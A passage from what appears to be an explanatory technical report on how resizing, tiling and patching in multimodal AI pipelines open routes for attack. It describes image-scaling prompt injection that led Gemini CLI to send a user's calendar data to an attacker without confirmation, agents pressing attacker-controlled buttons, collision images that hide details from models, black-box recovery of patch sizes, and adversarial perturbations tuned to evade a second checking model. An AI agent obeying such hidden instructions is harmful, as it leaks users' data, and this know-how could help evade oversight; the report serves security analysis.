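A picture that fills only part of a large screen can become very small, even though no pipeline described so far reduces a whole screenshot to 64 pixels. Suppose a browser displays one of these 512-pixel scenes at full size on a screen 3840 pixels wide. If the agent software sends the screenshot at 1280 by 720, the scene reaches the model about 171 pixels wide. That falls between two tested sizes, at which the attack's average success rate was 17.68 and 6.85 per cent. Under the higher Claude limit, the scene is about 343 pixels wide, where the average success rate was below 6 per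 cent. At GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting, which is not the default, it shrinks to 68 pixels, close to the size at which the attack works best. These comparisons are rough, because Zhao and colleagues tested other models and shrank each picture on its own rather than as part of a screenshot.

An attacker might get the same scale factor at a more ordinary output size by using a larger file. For example, a scene 4,096 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 8 to reach 512. The study did not try this. It might defeat the concealment, because a person viewing the whole file on an ordinary monitor would also see a shrunken copy, and the letters could appear in it.

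Trail of Bits got its results without such extreme shrinking because its images determine each pixel of the output. If the attacker knows the kernel and the output size, the downscaled image can show almost any text sharply, including an instruction long enough to name a tool and a destination for the data. The scenes generated by Zhao and colleagues determine only broad patches of light and dark. Their example texts are one to three words long, and a 64-pixel picture has little room for more. But their images still work after changes of kernel that would destroy a pixel-exact attack.

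### From reading to obeying

Zhao and colleagues also tested what agents do with the text. They built a web page with one of their images on the right and a form on the left. The form had two text fields, a selector, three ordinary buttons and ten elements representing things an attacker controls. The agents used a 1920 by 1080 pixel browser window, and the page displayed the image at its full 512 pixels.

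In each run, the agent counted as noticing the hidden instruction if it wrote the instruction out, and as acting on it if it used one of the attacker's elements or typed text that served the attacker. The baseline columns show results for comparison images.

| Outcome | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
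| Acted on it | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Did both in the same run | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

The study does not define the baseline images. Gemini-3-Flash detected an instruction in more than a third of them, so the baseline images probably contained planted text too. If so, the table compares two ways of hiding text and does not show how often an agent would press the same buttons beside an ordinary picture.

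With 300 cases, the rates for acting correspond to only 12 runs versus 7 for Gemini-3-Flash and 11 versus 5 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

The task's wording also helped the attacker by telling the agents to inspect the image for hidden text, identify it, and use the page's controls to finish the job. Ordinary users do not ask agents to search images for hidden text. In the earlier test, which asked only for a description of the image and a report of any text, Gemini-3-Flash missed the words in at least 163 of the 300 images at 512 pixels. As an agent, it found them in 203 images displayed at the same size, so it must have found the words in at least 66 images where it had missed them before. The hint about hidden text is the most likely reason, though some shrinking of the screenshot before it reached the model may also have contributed.

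Even with that help, the agents rarely obeyed. Gemini-3-Flash acted in 12 of the 203 runs in which it wrote out the instruction, or 6 per cent. GPT-4o noticed the text less than half as often but acted in 11 of 91 such runs, or 12 per cent, so the two agents were compromised at almost the same overall rate. How well a model reads hidden instructions is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will follow them.

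### From obeying to harm

Pressing an attacker's button on the test page only ended the run. An attack can do real damage only if the agent has access to something valuable and permission to use it. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack under these conditions on Gemini CLI, which it had connected to Zapier, a service that passes data between applications such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

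The user uploaded an image that appeared harmless, and the program did not show the downscaled version. The model read the hidden instruction and called Zapier's tools, which sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The program never asked the user to approve anything. Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for Zapier's MCP server, which turned on a setting called "trust".

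According to the Gemini CLI documentation, this setting skips every confirmation for tools from that server and is off by default. The theft therefore depended on a configuration that overrode the default. With the setting off, the program requests confirmation before it runs a tool, and the user can approve that single call, always allow the tool, always allow the whole server, or cancel. A user who tires of these requests and always allows the server removes the same safeguard.

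The "trust" setting was still available in November 2026. According to Google's *Trusted Folders* documentation, Gemini CLI also lists the MCP servers in a project folder's configuration, and any settings that would override the user's own, before the user marks the folder as trusted. This could expose a dangerous configuration in a project that came from somebody else, but it would not flag one the user had installed personally. Both controls govern tools and configuration files and leave image resizing unchanged, so hidden words can still reach the model.

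Users may miss these instructions even if they inspect the image carefully, because the interface may not show them the version the model receives. Vertex AI Studio, for example, displayed the full-size image while the model received the downscaled one.

*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk on the work, mentions unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, but the original post documents data theft only for Gemini CLI with Zapier connected. In a chat with no tools attached, the same hidden text could mislead the user through the model's answer, but it could not send the user's calendar data anywhere.

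## Details that downscaling removes without trace

Hidden instructions appear in the model view but not in the source view. Downscaling can also cause the opposite failure, where the model view lacks something a person plainly sees on the screen.

Suppose software halves the width of a grey image by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs, as Pillow's "box" kernel does. Two pixels at brightness 100 become one pixel at 100. If someone adds 20 to the left pixel and subtracts 20 from the right one, the average of 120 and 80 is still 100. Repeating this change over an area draws fine light and dark stripes in the original image but leaves the downscaled image that the model receives exactly as it was.

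### The null space of a resize

The change (+20, −20) is in the null space of the averaging operation. The null space of a linear operation A is the set of all changes v for which Av = 0. Adding such a v to any image x leaves the output unchanged, because A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax. The 4 by 4 example is a simpler case, where any change limited to the 12 pixels that nearest neighbour ignored is in the null space of that operation.

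Every downscale produces fewer numbers than it receives, so it has a null space, a set of changes to the input that don't affect the output. Shrinking a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1280 by 720 reduces 8,294,400 values per colour channel to 921,600, so at least 7,372,800 independent kinds of change, eight-ninths of the total, are lost. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, software that enlarges an averaged medical scan has to guess the missing structure from prior knowledge.

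Later steps in the pipeline cannot recover what downscaling removes. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, show that if a system begins with a linear step, any change in that step's null space leaves the final output unchanged, however complicated the rest of the system is. They demonstrated this on a small classifier of handwritten digits whose first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 32, leaving a null space of 752 dimensions. This let them build images that a person saw as one digit and the network confidently recognised as another.

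Vision encoders can also discard detail in the layer that turns each patch into a token. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured this layer's null space in several standard encoders. ViT-base with 32-pixel patches maps each patch's 3,072 colour values to 768 numbers, which leaves a null space of 2,304 dimensions. With 16-pixel patches, the null space has only 2 dimensions in ViT-base and none in the larger ViT-large. When patches are small, the resize is therefore more likely than this layer to remove a detail.

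### Patterns that fit into ordinary pixels

An 8-bit image stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so most of the null space is useless for building an actual picture. A typical null-space pattern contains fractions, and once these are rounded, the pattern no longer cancels exactly. *Certified Interface Aliases* tested 72 rounded patterns as a control. About 1 per cent of the output values still differed, and none produced an exact collision, in which two different source images become identical, bit for bit, in the model view.

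Their solution was to work with the resizer's own arithmetic. The resizers they targeted store the kernel's weights as integers, so up to the final rounding the resize is a matrix K of whole numbers. The task is then to find a pattern v of whole numbers, not all zero, such that

Kv = 0 and no entry of v is larger than 255 in size.

The limit of 255 is the largest possible difference between two 8-bit pixels. For bicubic resizing at a scale factor of 2, the smallest pattern is (1, −3, 3, −1), which can be checked by hand. With anti-aliasing and a = −0.5, each output pixel is a weighted sum of eight source pixels along a row, with weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, in units of 1/256. The groups of eight for neighbouring output pixels start two source pixels apart, so a correctly placed pattern overlaps five of these groups.

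| Output pixel | Weights that fall on the pattern | Effect of (1, −3, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9, −3 (first two entries only) | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| 2 | 111, 29, −9, −3 | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 29, 111, 111, 29 | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| 4 | −3, −9, 29, 111 | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| 5 | −3, −9 (last two entries only) | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible, with changes of 20, −60, 60 and −20 levels, but it still cancels when the image is downscaled. Moving the pattern one pixel sideways stops it from cancelling, and with the same weights, the nearest output pixels would change by about 10 levels.

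The researchers repeated the pattern along chosen rows of the image, which produced visible horizontal bands. The resize processes rows first, and each altered row gives the same output as the original row, so the vertical pass receives the same input for both images. The researchers also used the same method to draw a 3 and an 8 that became identical after resizing.

### Which kernels and scale factors allow it

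*Certified Interface Aliases* proves that if an image is wide enough, every downscaler with integer weights completely removes some whole-number patterns. It remains only to check whether one of them is small enough for 8-bit pixels.

The vanishing patterns form a lattice, a regular grid of points in which the sum of any two points is another point. The researchers' program, AliasForge, takes a window of W neighbouring pixel columns, computes a set of short patterns from which all the others in that window can be built, and searches for one that fits. If it finds none, it can often prove that none exists there, using the bound

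largest entry of v ≥ (length of the shortest b*) / √W,

where the vectors b* are the building blocks after the program has made them perpendicular to one another. A bound above 255 rules the window out. The calculation needs only the resize settings and never consults the model.

The table shows the largest entry in the pattern the program found for each combination of kernel and scale factor. All four kernels are Pillow's anti-aliased versions.

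| Kernel | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | untested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | ruled out | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | ruled out | 3 | 13 | ruled out | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lanczos | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | unresolved | 35 | 16 |

For Lanczos at a factor of 2, any vanishing pattern away from the image's edges must contain an entry of at least 63,150. For bicubic, such patterns were found only at whole-number factors, but for box and bilinear they exist even at a factor of 3.01, so a fractional scale factor does not protect against them in general.

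Area averaging does poorly against patterns that vanish in downscaling. At whole-number scaling factors, it is the same operation as the box kernel, which the simplest such patterns can exploit. The blending that exposed hidden pictures in Quiring and colleagues' tests also lets opposite changes to pixels cancel out.

The researchers then screened 20 bicubic configurations taken from released models, each with a stated input and output size. They could construct a pattern for 17 of them (85 per cent), which had downscaling factors of 2, 3, 4 and 6, and ruled one out for the other three, which had factors of 1.5 and 2.5. The share of images exposed in use may be different, because the factor depends on the size of the incoming image, and four of the configurations used sizes other than the model's default.

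The same developer choice can matter a lot for screenshots. Shrinking a 3840-pixel-wide screen to 1280 pixels uses a factor of exactly 3, at which bicubic, bilinear and box filters all allow patterns that disappear completely. Claude's higher limit gives a factor of about 1.49, which the experiments did not cover.

### Identical pairs on three models

For the main experiment, the researchers built pairs of images, one with two bands and the other with three, and wrote a statement for each pair that was true of only one image. They ran both images through a model's real preprocessing and compared cryptographic hashes of the full output, including the array's shape and other metadata. All the bands were made of the vanishing pattern, so neither image had any bands in the model view.

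All 15 pairs collided on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and all 10 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, both at a downscaling factor of 2. VisualPRM-8B was harder to attack because it receives nine tiles shrunk by a factor of 2 and a thumbnail shrunk by a factor of 6, and a pattern has to vanish under both resizes. The program found such a pattern, with a largest entry of 7, and all 20 pairs collided, but this changed some pixels by 140 levels. Sending a thumbnail along with the tiles therefore doesn't guarantee that either will preserve the detail.

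None of the 147 controls collided. The controls were 45 patterns of the same strength and in the same place but outside the null space, 30 attempts in which the processor did not shrink the image, and the 72 rounded patterns. The models' raw output scores were identical within each of the 18 pairs for which the researchers could compare them. Another 24 attempts, on the preprocessing of four other models, all succeeded.

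### Why further reasoning cannot help

Write Φ for the whole preprocessing pipeline, and let x₀ and x₁ be two images with Φ(x₀) = Φ(x₁). A statement is true of x₀ and false of x₁. A system that reads only the model view accepts the statement with some probability p, and p must be the same for both images because the input is the same. It is right about x₀ with probability p and right about x₁ with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy on the pair is

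½ × (p + (1 − p)) = ½.

This is the central theorem of *Certified Interface Aliases*. It holds for any model, however capable, and for anything the system does after preprocessing, such as reasoning for longer, taking a vote among many answers, or re-examining the preprocessed image. It requires that the system has no other access to the original image and that the accompanying text is the same for both images.

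If a share κ of all pairs in a test collide, the best possible accuracy is ½ on those and 1 on the rest:

κ × ½ + (1 − κ) × 1 = 1 − κ/2.

With 10 per cent of pairs colliding, for example, even a perfect reasoner would score at most 95 per cent.

The guarantee holds only if the two model views are exactly equal. If they differ in even one value, some system could in principle tell them apart, so a similarity score can't prove that downscaling removed a detail. A model's accuracy can't prove it either. With downscaling switched off, Qwen still scored between 49.75 and 50.28 per cent on average, even though its input contained the bands. A model's answers alone don't show whether it never received a detail or received it and didn't use it.

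Only new pixels that show the missing detail can help. On 80 colliding pairs, the researchers gave Qwen a higher-resolution crop of the image's centre, regardless of the question. Its accuracy rose on 13 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7. An agent's zoom action could do better if something prompted the model to use it. A rule that used the model's confidence to allocate extra computation assigned all 80 pairs either another look at the same input or further reasoning, neither of which could improve any of them.

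In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described cases where the correct answer changes but the model's internal state does not, the opposite of sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. They could replace almost all of an image's content without changing a classifier's scores for any of its 1,000 categories. They attributed this mainly to how classifiers are trained, which rewards relying on a few predictive features. Better training can reduce the problem, but it cannot help a model distinguish images that resizing has made identical.

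### How far this carries over to real images

The bands were easy to place on synthetic backgrounds but harder to place on ordinary pictures, because every altered pixel has to stay between 0 and 255 and very bright or very dark areas leave no room for the change. None of the 200 benchmark images tested had a size that gave a whole-number factor, so they were first resized to 896 by 896, which made the factor 2. A solid band across the picture worked on none of them. Shorter marks on suitable rows gave 48 colliding pairs, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, between the construction and the resize also voids the guarantee.

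The exclusions are also limited to patterns that cancel before the final rounding and therefore work on any background with enough room. Two particular images could still become identical if rounding hides a small difference between them.

A pipeline that does not shrink the image, such as GPT-6 Astra's "original" setting on a 3840 by 2160 screen, avoids this loss because no pixel values cancel out. But a model that supports native resolution may still limit image size. Schild and de Melo (2026) point out in *Can't Find Waldo* that Pixtral and the Qwen models shrink or crop an image once it exceeds their token budget. They classify the resulting loss separately from failures caused by weak attention or badly placed patch boundaries.

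Most details that disappear do so because they are small, without any special pattern. Vohra and Xu (*Know When to Zoom*, 2026) measured this with an eye exam of five-character codes printed on grey backgrounds of different sizes. The table gives the height of a capital letter, in source pixels, at which a model read half the codes correctly.

| Model and setting | 1024 × 768 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
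|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 4.3 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "high" (same as default) | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |

On a canvas slightly wider than a 4K screen, normal small text of about 16 pixels survives all of these settings, but fine print may not. The older Claude limit matters because Claude Code still shrinks screenshots to fit it.

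When the text was far too small, the models rarely claimed to have read it, but a thick red ring around the label survived the shrinking, showing that something was there. Vohra and Xu tested photographs without such a marker, using multiple-choice questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo and right from enlarged pieces. In about half of these cases, the Claude and Gemini models said they could not tell. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 and 48 per cent of cases, the two Claude models in 5 and 9 per cent. Claude's doubt is therefore a useful signal to zoom when a detail is blurred or tiny. It would probably be a poorer signal for an exact collision, which leaves no visible blur to cause doubt.

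*Certified Interface Aliases* uses its image pairs to measure models, not to attack an agent, although it notes that an adversary could choose a suitable image size. Any security use is therefore an inference. A page's owner might draw a condition of sale into a picture with fine hatching, so that a person reviewing a full-size recording would see it but the agent that accepted the terms would never have received it. The owner would need to know the downscaling kernel and scale factor, the picture would have to be placed exactly on the screen, and the capture could not use lossy compression. Printing the condition in letters 6 pixels high would be far easier and would work against many more pipelines, though a person might overlook it too.

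## Tiles, crops and the patch grid

Besides shrinking an image, some pipelines cut it into tiles and send them along with a small copy of the whole image. Vision encoders then divide what they receive into patches. These cuts can split a word or separate a small mark from its surroundings. They also cause regular mistakes that an outsider can use to locate the patch edges.

### Three ways to fit a screen into a model

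The simplest pipelines resize every image to one fixed square. Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, uses 896 by 896 pixels. When a user named Marbuel asked about other shapes in the Hugging Face thread *Image tokenization*, a Google representative replied that the encoder struggles with non-square and high-resolution images and may lose detail. If the software resizes a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to fill the square, the width shrinks by a factor of 2.1 but the height by only 1.2, so letters come out narrow as well as small. If it pads the screenshot with blank space instead, the letters keep their shape, but both sides shrink by a factor of 2.1.

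Tiling keeps more detail. The software picks a grid that suits the image's shape, resizes the image to fit the grid and cuts it into equal tiles. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into tokens, processes each tile as a separate image. The software usually adds a thumbnail of the whole image to help the model relate the tiles to one another. Later models in the open-weight LLaVA and InternVL families use this design, as does OpenAI's GPT-4o.

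Native-resolution pipelines, such as those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-VL family, don't use tiles. The software adjusts each side to a whole number of patches, and larger images produce more tokens, up to a budget. Claude's pipeline is similar, except that it pads the edges. Google's *Vision understanding* describes open models that let the developer choose a budget from 70 to 1,120 tokens. The software allows up to nine patches per token, so a budget of 280 tokens allows 2,520 patches, and it shrinks the image to fit.

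### GPT-4o's six tiles and what replaced them

OpenAI still documents the tile rule for GPT-4o. At the "high" detail setting, the servers shrink the image to fit within a 2,048-pixel square, then shrink it again if its shorter side exceeds 768 pixels. They cover the result with 512-pixel tiles.

A 1920 by 1080 screenshot already fits within the large square. Reducing its height to 768 pixels shrinks it by a factor of about 1.4, which makes it 1,365 pixels wide. Six tiles, in three columns and two rows, cover that area. Each tile uses 170 tokens and the overview uses 85, for a total of 1,105. The overview is only 512 pixels wide, so the screenshot is shrunk by a factor of 3.75 to fit it.

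How much the rule shrinks an image depends on the image's shape. In *Token Usage for Images Remains Constant Regardless of Size*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who worked through many sizes gives two examples that each produce four tiles: a 3000 by 3000 image, which the servers reduce to 768 by 768, and a 2000 by 500 image, which they leave unchanged. An attacker who supplies a file can therefore partly control its scale factor by choosing its shape.

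OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still uses tiles, but GPT-5.2 and its successors cover the image directly with 32-pixel patches. At their default settings, these newer models can process a 1920 by 1080 screenshot without shrinking it, using 2,040 patches in 60 columns and 34 rows.

With Gemini 3, Google also replaced its older method, called Pan and Scan, with a variable number of tokens, according to its *Image understanding* page for cloud customers. Google's guide to the Gemini API, also titled *Image understanding*, gives a rough formula for the older method. It divides the image's shorter side by 1.5 to get the crop size, then counts how many crops cover the image. By this formula, a 960 by 540 image has a crop size of 360 pixels and needs six crops, as does every screen with the same proportions, whatever its resolution. Since each tile measures 768 by 768 pixels, the 1,440-pixel crops of a 3840 by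 2160 screen would have to shrink by a factor of about 1.9.

The table compares what each design does to the same 1920 by 1080 screenshot.

| Pipeline | What the model receives | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, one square | 896 × 896, if the software stretches the image | 2.1 across, 1.2 down |
| GPT-4o, "high" | Six tiles covering 1365 × 768, and an overview 512 pixels wide | 1.4 for the tiles, 3.75 for the overview |
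| Claude models before 4.7 | 1456 × 819, plus padding | 1.3 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1920 × 1080, plus padding | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and later, default | 1920 × 1080 | 1.0 |

For a screen of this size, tiling is now mostly a concern with older commercial models and with open-weight models that people run themselves.

### Marks that survive in only one copy

Suppose a screenshot shows a price of 12.50, and the decimal point is a black square two pixels wide on a white background. In GPT-4o's tiles, the point is 1.4 pixels wide. With area averaging, at least one pixel stays half black or darker, wherever the point falls. In the overview, the point is about half a pixel wide. It darkens a single pixel by at most 28 per cent, or four neighbouring pixels by 7 per cent each if it falls on a corner. The model can still detect the point in the tile, but a pipeline that sends only the overview practically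 erases it.

OpenAI's "low" setting sends only a small copy of the image. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola tested GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro Vision, a benchmark of exam questions presented as images. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent at "low" and 79.0 per cent at the default. The low setting also cost more per question, because the model's extra reasoning cost more than the image tokens saved.

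The overview can also show something that the tiles do not, such as the words in Zhao, Ji and colleagues' textured scenes. If a page displays one of these 512-pixel scenes on a 1920-pixel-wide screen, the scene is about 364 pixels wide in GPT-4o's tiles and 137 in the overview. The overview width is close to the 128-pixel size at which the attack worked on GPT-4o about 15 per cent of the time. A tiled pipeline therefore gives an attacker two scale factors to target in a single request. It is harder to build an attack that stays hidden in both the tiles and the overview, as was found with the pairs of images built to collide across both.

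Tile edges can also cut through text. If GPT-4o's tiles start at the top left and do not overlap, the cuts fall 720 and 1,440 pixels from the left edge of the original screenshot and 720 pixels from the top. A line of text that crosses the horizontal cut has the tops of its letters in one tile and the bottoms in another, so the model has to combine the two tiles or rely on the overview. But a capital 12 pixels high in the screenshot is about 3 pixels high in the overview. Vohra and Xu found that newer models needed characters roughly 4 pixels high to read half of the codes in their tests correctly, even without any shrinking.

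A model may still join the two halves, since it receives the tokens from all the tiles together. OpenAI does not document whether the tiles overlap or how often GPT-4o misreads text at their edges. A page owner who knew the agent's window size could place a line of small print across a cut, but there is no evidence that this would work reliably. In a native-resolution pipeline, patch edges cut through nearly every letter, but models still read ordinary text well because they learned to read from patches.

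### Finding the patch edges from outside

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) used a simple counting task to find the patch edges of models available only through a public interface. Each test image was a square grid, usually six cells by six. The team filled each cell at random with one of eight strong colours and asked the model for the grid's size. A person can answer easily, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply at certain cell sizes.

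Suppose the patches are 14 pixels wide and the cells 42. Each cell then holds exactly three by three patches, and every edge between cells falls between two patches. Each patch contains a single plain colour. If the cells are 45 pixels wide instead, many edges run through the middle of a patch, and the resulting tokens carry a sharp contrast that helps the model count. In general, the edges disappear from the patches when

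D = kP,

where D is the width of a cell when it reaches the encoder, P is the width of a patch and k is any whole number.

The information survives alignment. A red cell beside a blue one still produces red patches beside blue patches, so a model that compared neighbouring tokens carefully could count the cells. Unlike the exact collisions in *Certified Interface Aliases*, which defeat every possible model, this blind spot depends on how current models use their tokens. Better training might remove it, although Claude 4.5, which reasons better than Claude 3.7, had the same blind spot.

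The team turned the blind spot into a measurement with three stages: a sweep, a padding test and a consistency check.

In the sweep, they varied the cell size and measured the model's accuracy at each value. If the pipeline roughly preserves the image's size, accuracy drops at regular intervals, and the interval equals the patch size. To avoid judging this by eye, they calculated a score for every candidate interval T:

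t(T) = (mean accuracy at multiples of T − mean accuracy at other sizes) ÷ standard error.

A strongly negative score means accuracy is lower at multiples of T. The accuracies were then shuffled among the cell sizes many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a score that low.

For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, the drops came at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which gives a patch size of 14. For GPT-4.1-mini, they came at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which gives 16. The method also gave 16 for Qwen3-VL and 14 for Qwen2.5-VL, and anyone can check those two results because the models' configurations are public.

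GPT-4o showed no regular drops in the sweep, which is what a pipeline that resizes every image to the same square should produce. After resizing, the cells of a six-by-six grid that fills the image are always one-sixth as wide as that square, so changing the cell size in the original doesn't change where the edges fall.

The padding test gets around this. The team placed the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas and kept the canvas the same size while varying the cells. If the canvas is L pixels wide and the pipeline resizes it to S, a cell of width D reaches the encoder with width D × S/L. Setting this equal to a multiple of the patch size P gives drops at regular intervals of

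T = PL/S.

On a 448-pixel canvas, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped every 14 pixels, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. This ratio predicts intervals of 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the measured intervals matched all three predictions. Together, these matches are better evidence than any single test. On the 448-pixel canvas, an interval of 21 pixels looked as unlikely to be due to chance as 14, and on the 544-pixel canvas the evidence for 17 was fairly weak (p = 0.01).

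The padding test gives only the ratio between the fixed size and the patch size, which is the same for a 448-pixel square with 14-pixel patches as for a 512-pixel square with 16-pixel patches. To distinguish between such candidates, the team used a consistency check. They resized each test image to a candidate size before sending it, and compared the model's answer with its answer to the original image. The pipeline should leave a copy at the correct size unchanged but has to resize a copy at a wrong size again, so answers at the correct size should match the original answers more often.

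In the comparison between 512 and 448 pixels, only the 512-pixel copy matched the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel copy did so in 109. The other 771 cases were ties. The team calculated

z = (320 − 109) ÷ √(320 + 109) ≈ 10.2,

well above their threshold of 3.1. The 512-pixel copies also clearly beat those at 480 and 544, while the other candidates were nearly equal to one another. The result for GPT-4o was thus a fixed 512-pixel input with 16-pixel patches. On InternVL 3.5, the same check correctly chose 448.

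### How secret the patch size was

Providers already publish much of what this method recovers. OpenAI documents that GPT-4o's "low" setting, which the team used for most of its tests, reduces the image to a 512-pixel copy. Regular drops also appeared in tests at "high" and "auto". Anthropic documents blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI documents 32-pixel patches for GPT-4.1-mini.

These documented figures are exactly twice the sizes that Hu and colleagues measured, probably because the encoder first makes smaller patches and then merges every four into one token. Google's open models similarly combine up to nine patches into one token. Claude's accuracy dropped at 42 and 70 pixels, which are multiples of 14 but not of 28, so the smaller patches seem to exist. If so, the method revealed a detail that the documentation leaves out.

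The full measurement took about 48,000 queries per configuration. The team estimates that a sixth as many are enough to show the effect, at a cost of $10 to $50. The method assumes that the pipeline doesn't crop the image and treats height and width alike. It may fail if the pipeline resizes images at random, which the team suggests as a defence.

A change of pipeline can be even easier to notice. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2*, a user reports showing two models a black-and-white checkerboard aligned with the patches. GPT-5.1, which uses tiles, described it correctly, but GPT-5.2 answered that the image was completely black. The user had also noticed that OpenAI charged a different number of tokens for the same picture on each model, and concluded that it had switched from tiles to patches, which OpenAI's guide now confirms. A single picture is little evidence of how often the failure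 occurs. But when a provider charges by the patch, the bill alone can reveal part of its pipeline.

### What the attacker gains

Hu and colleagues then used the recovered settings to design adversarial perturbations that would affect one model but not another. A black-box attacker usually computes the perturbation on open-weight surrogate models and hopes that it transfers to the target, but resizing in the commercial pipeline may disturb it.

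The team therefore put a copy of each pipeline in front of three surrogate models. To attack GPT-4o and spare Claude 3.7, they looked for the perturbation that minimises

loss after GPT-4o's pipeline − α × loss after Claude's pipeline,

added up over the surrogates. The loss is low when the surrogate's output matches the attacker's chosen category, and α sets how much weight to give to sparing Claude. The solution favours patterns that survive one pipeline and not the other.

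The test used 1,000 photographs and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The commercial model under attack described each altered photograph, and the attack succeeded only if GPT-4.1 judged that the description fitted the attacker's category and not the true one. SSA-CWA and AnyAttack are two earlier methods.

| Images | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
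| SSA-CWA | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| AnyAttack | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Not tuned to a pipeline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Tuned to GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Tuned to Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Tuning the images to GPT-4o raised their success rate on that model by 8 percentage points and cut it to a third on Claude. This could help an attacker when a second model checks the agent's input. Tuning to Claude was much less selective, as those images still worked more than three times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude. Most of the difference between the two models must therefore come from something other than their preprocessing.

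The experiment also does not show how much the correct settings mattered. Unlike the untuned attack, the tuned one simulates the pipelines and is designed to fail on one model. Hu and colleagues do not report a run with deliberately wrong settings, which would separate the two effects. The method also could not distinguish two models with identical pipelines.

An attacker who only wants to fool GPT-4o could get most of the attack's success from the untuned images. Some of that success came from random cropping while the images were being computed, which requires no knowledge of the target's pipeline.

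### Why training on many crops helps

A perturbation computed on one model often fails on another. *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) compares several earlier attacks on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. An attack succeeds if the altered image spoils the top-ranked text match. One attack, VLAttack, succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the CLIP model used to compute the perturbation, which has 16-pixel patches, but only 8.3 per cent of the time on a larger CLIP model with 14-pixel patches. The two models differ in more than patch size, so the grid is only one possible cause of the drop.

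The patch grid is a plausible reason why a small shift or resize can stop a perturbation from working. An encoder handles each patch as a unit, and moving an image sideways by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, so a perturbation that depends on one exact alignment may fail. A perturbation computed over many crops and sizes depends less on any particular alignment, because each pixel change has to help under many of them.

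Zhang and his co-authors targeted the patch borders. Their method enlarges the image and slides a crop window across it, sometimes by less than a patch, so that detail on a patch border in one crop lies inside a patch in another. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) had already found that random crops helped a targeted attack on older image classifiers transfer, provided the crops were not so large that the attack neglected local structure.

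*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to commercial multimodal models. Its method, M-Attack, starts with a source picture and a target picture, such as a dog and a car. At each step it takes a random crop of the source, resizes it to full size, and adjusts its pixels so that the surrogates represent it more like the target or a crop of the target. The surrogates have three different patch sizes. The paper reports success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, judged from the models' responses to the altered pictures.

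Matching whole pictures gave the closest match on the surrogates but the worst results on the commercial models, because the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates. Li and colleagues also suggest another reason why cropping helps, which is that it packs recognisable details of the target into small areas. Perturbations from earlier methods looked more like uniform noise, and about a fifth of the failed attempts produced vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract". Both explanations could be true, since a recognisable detail should also survive a grid shift better than noise does.

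Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack. At each step, the attack follows a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel. Even for heavily overlapping crops, the gradients differed widely on the pixels the crops shared. Their similarity fell below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical, once the shared area was less than 80 per cent of the two crops' combined area. When the crop of the target varied as well, the similarity was close to zero. Much of what the attack changed therefore helped one crop but not the next.

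Their improved method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from many crops before it changes the image. Each gradient consists of a part μ that all crops share and a part ξ that is peculiar to one crop. Averaging preserves μ, while the peculiar parts tend to cancel. For K crops, the remaining variance is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²,

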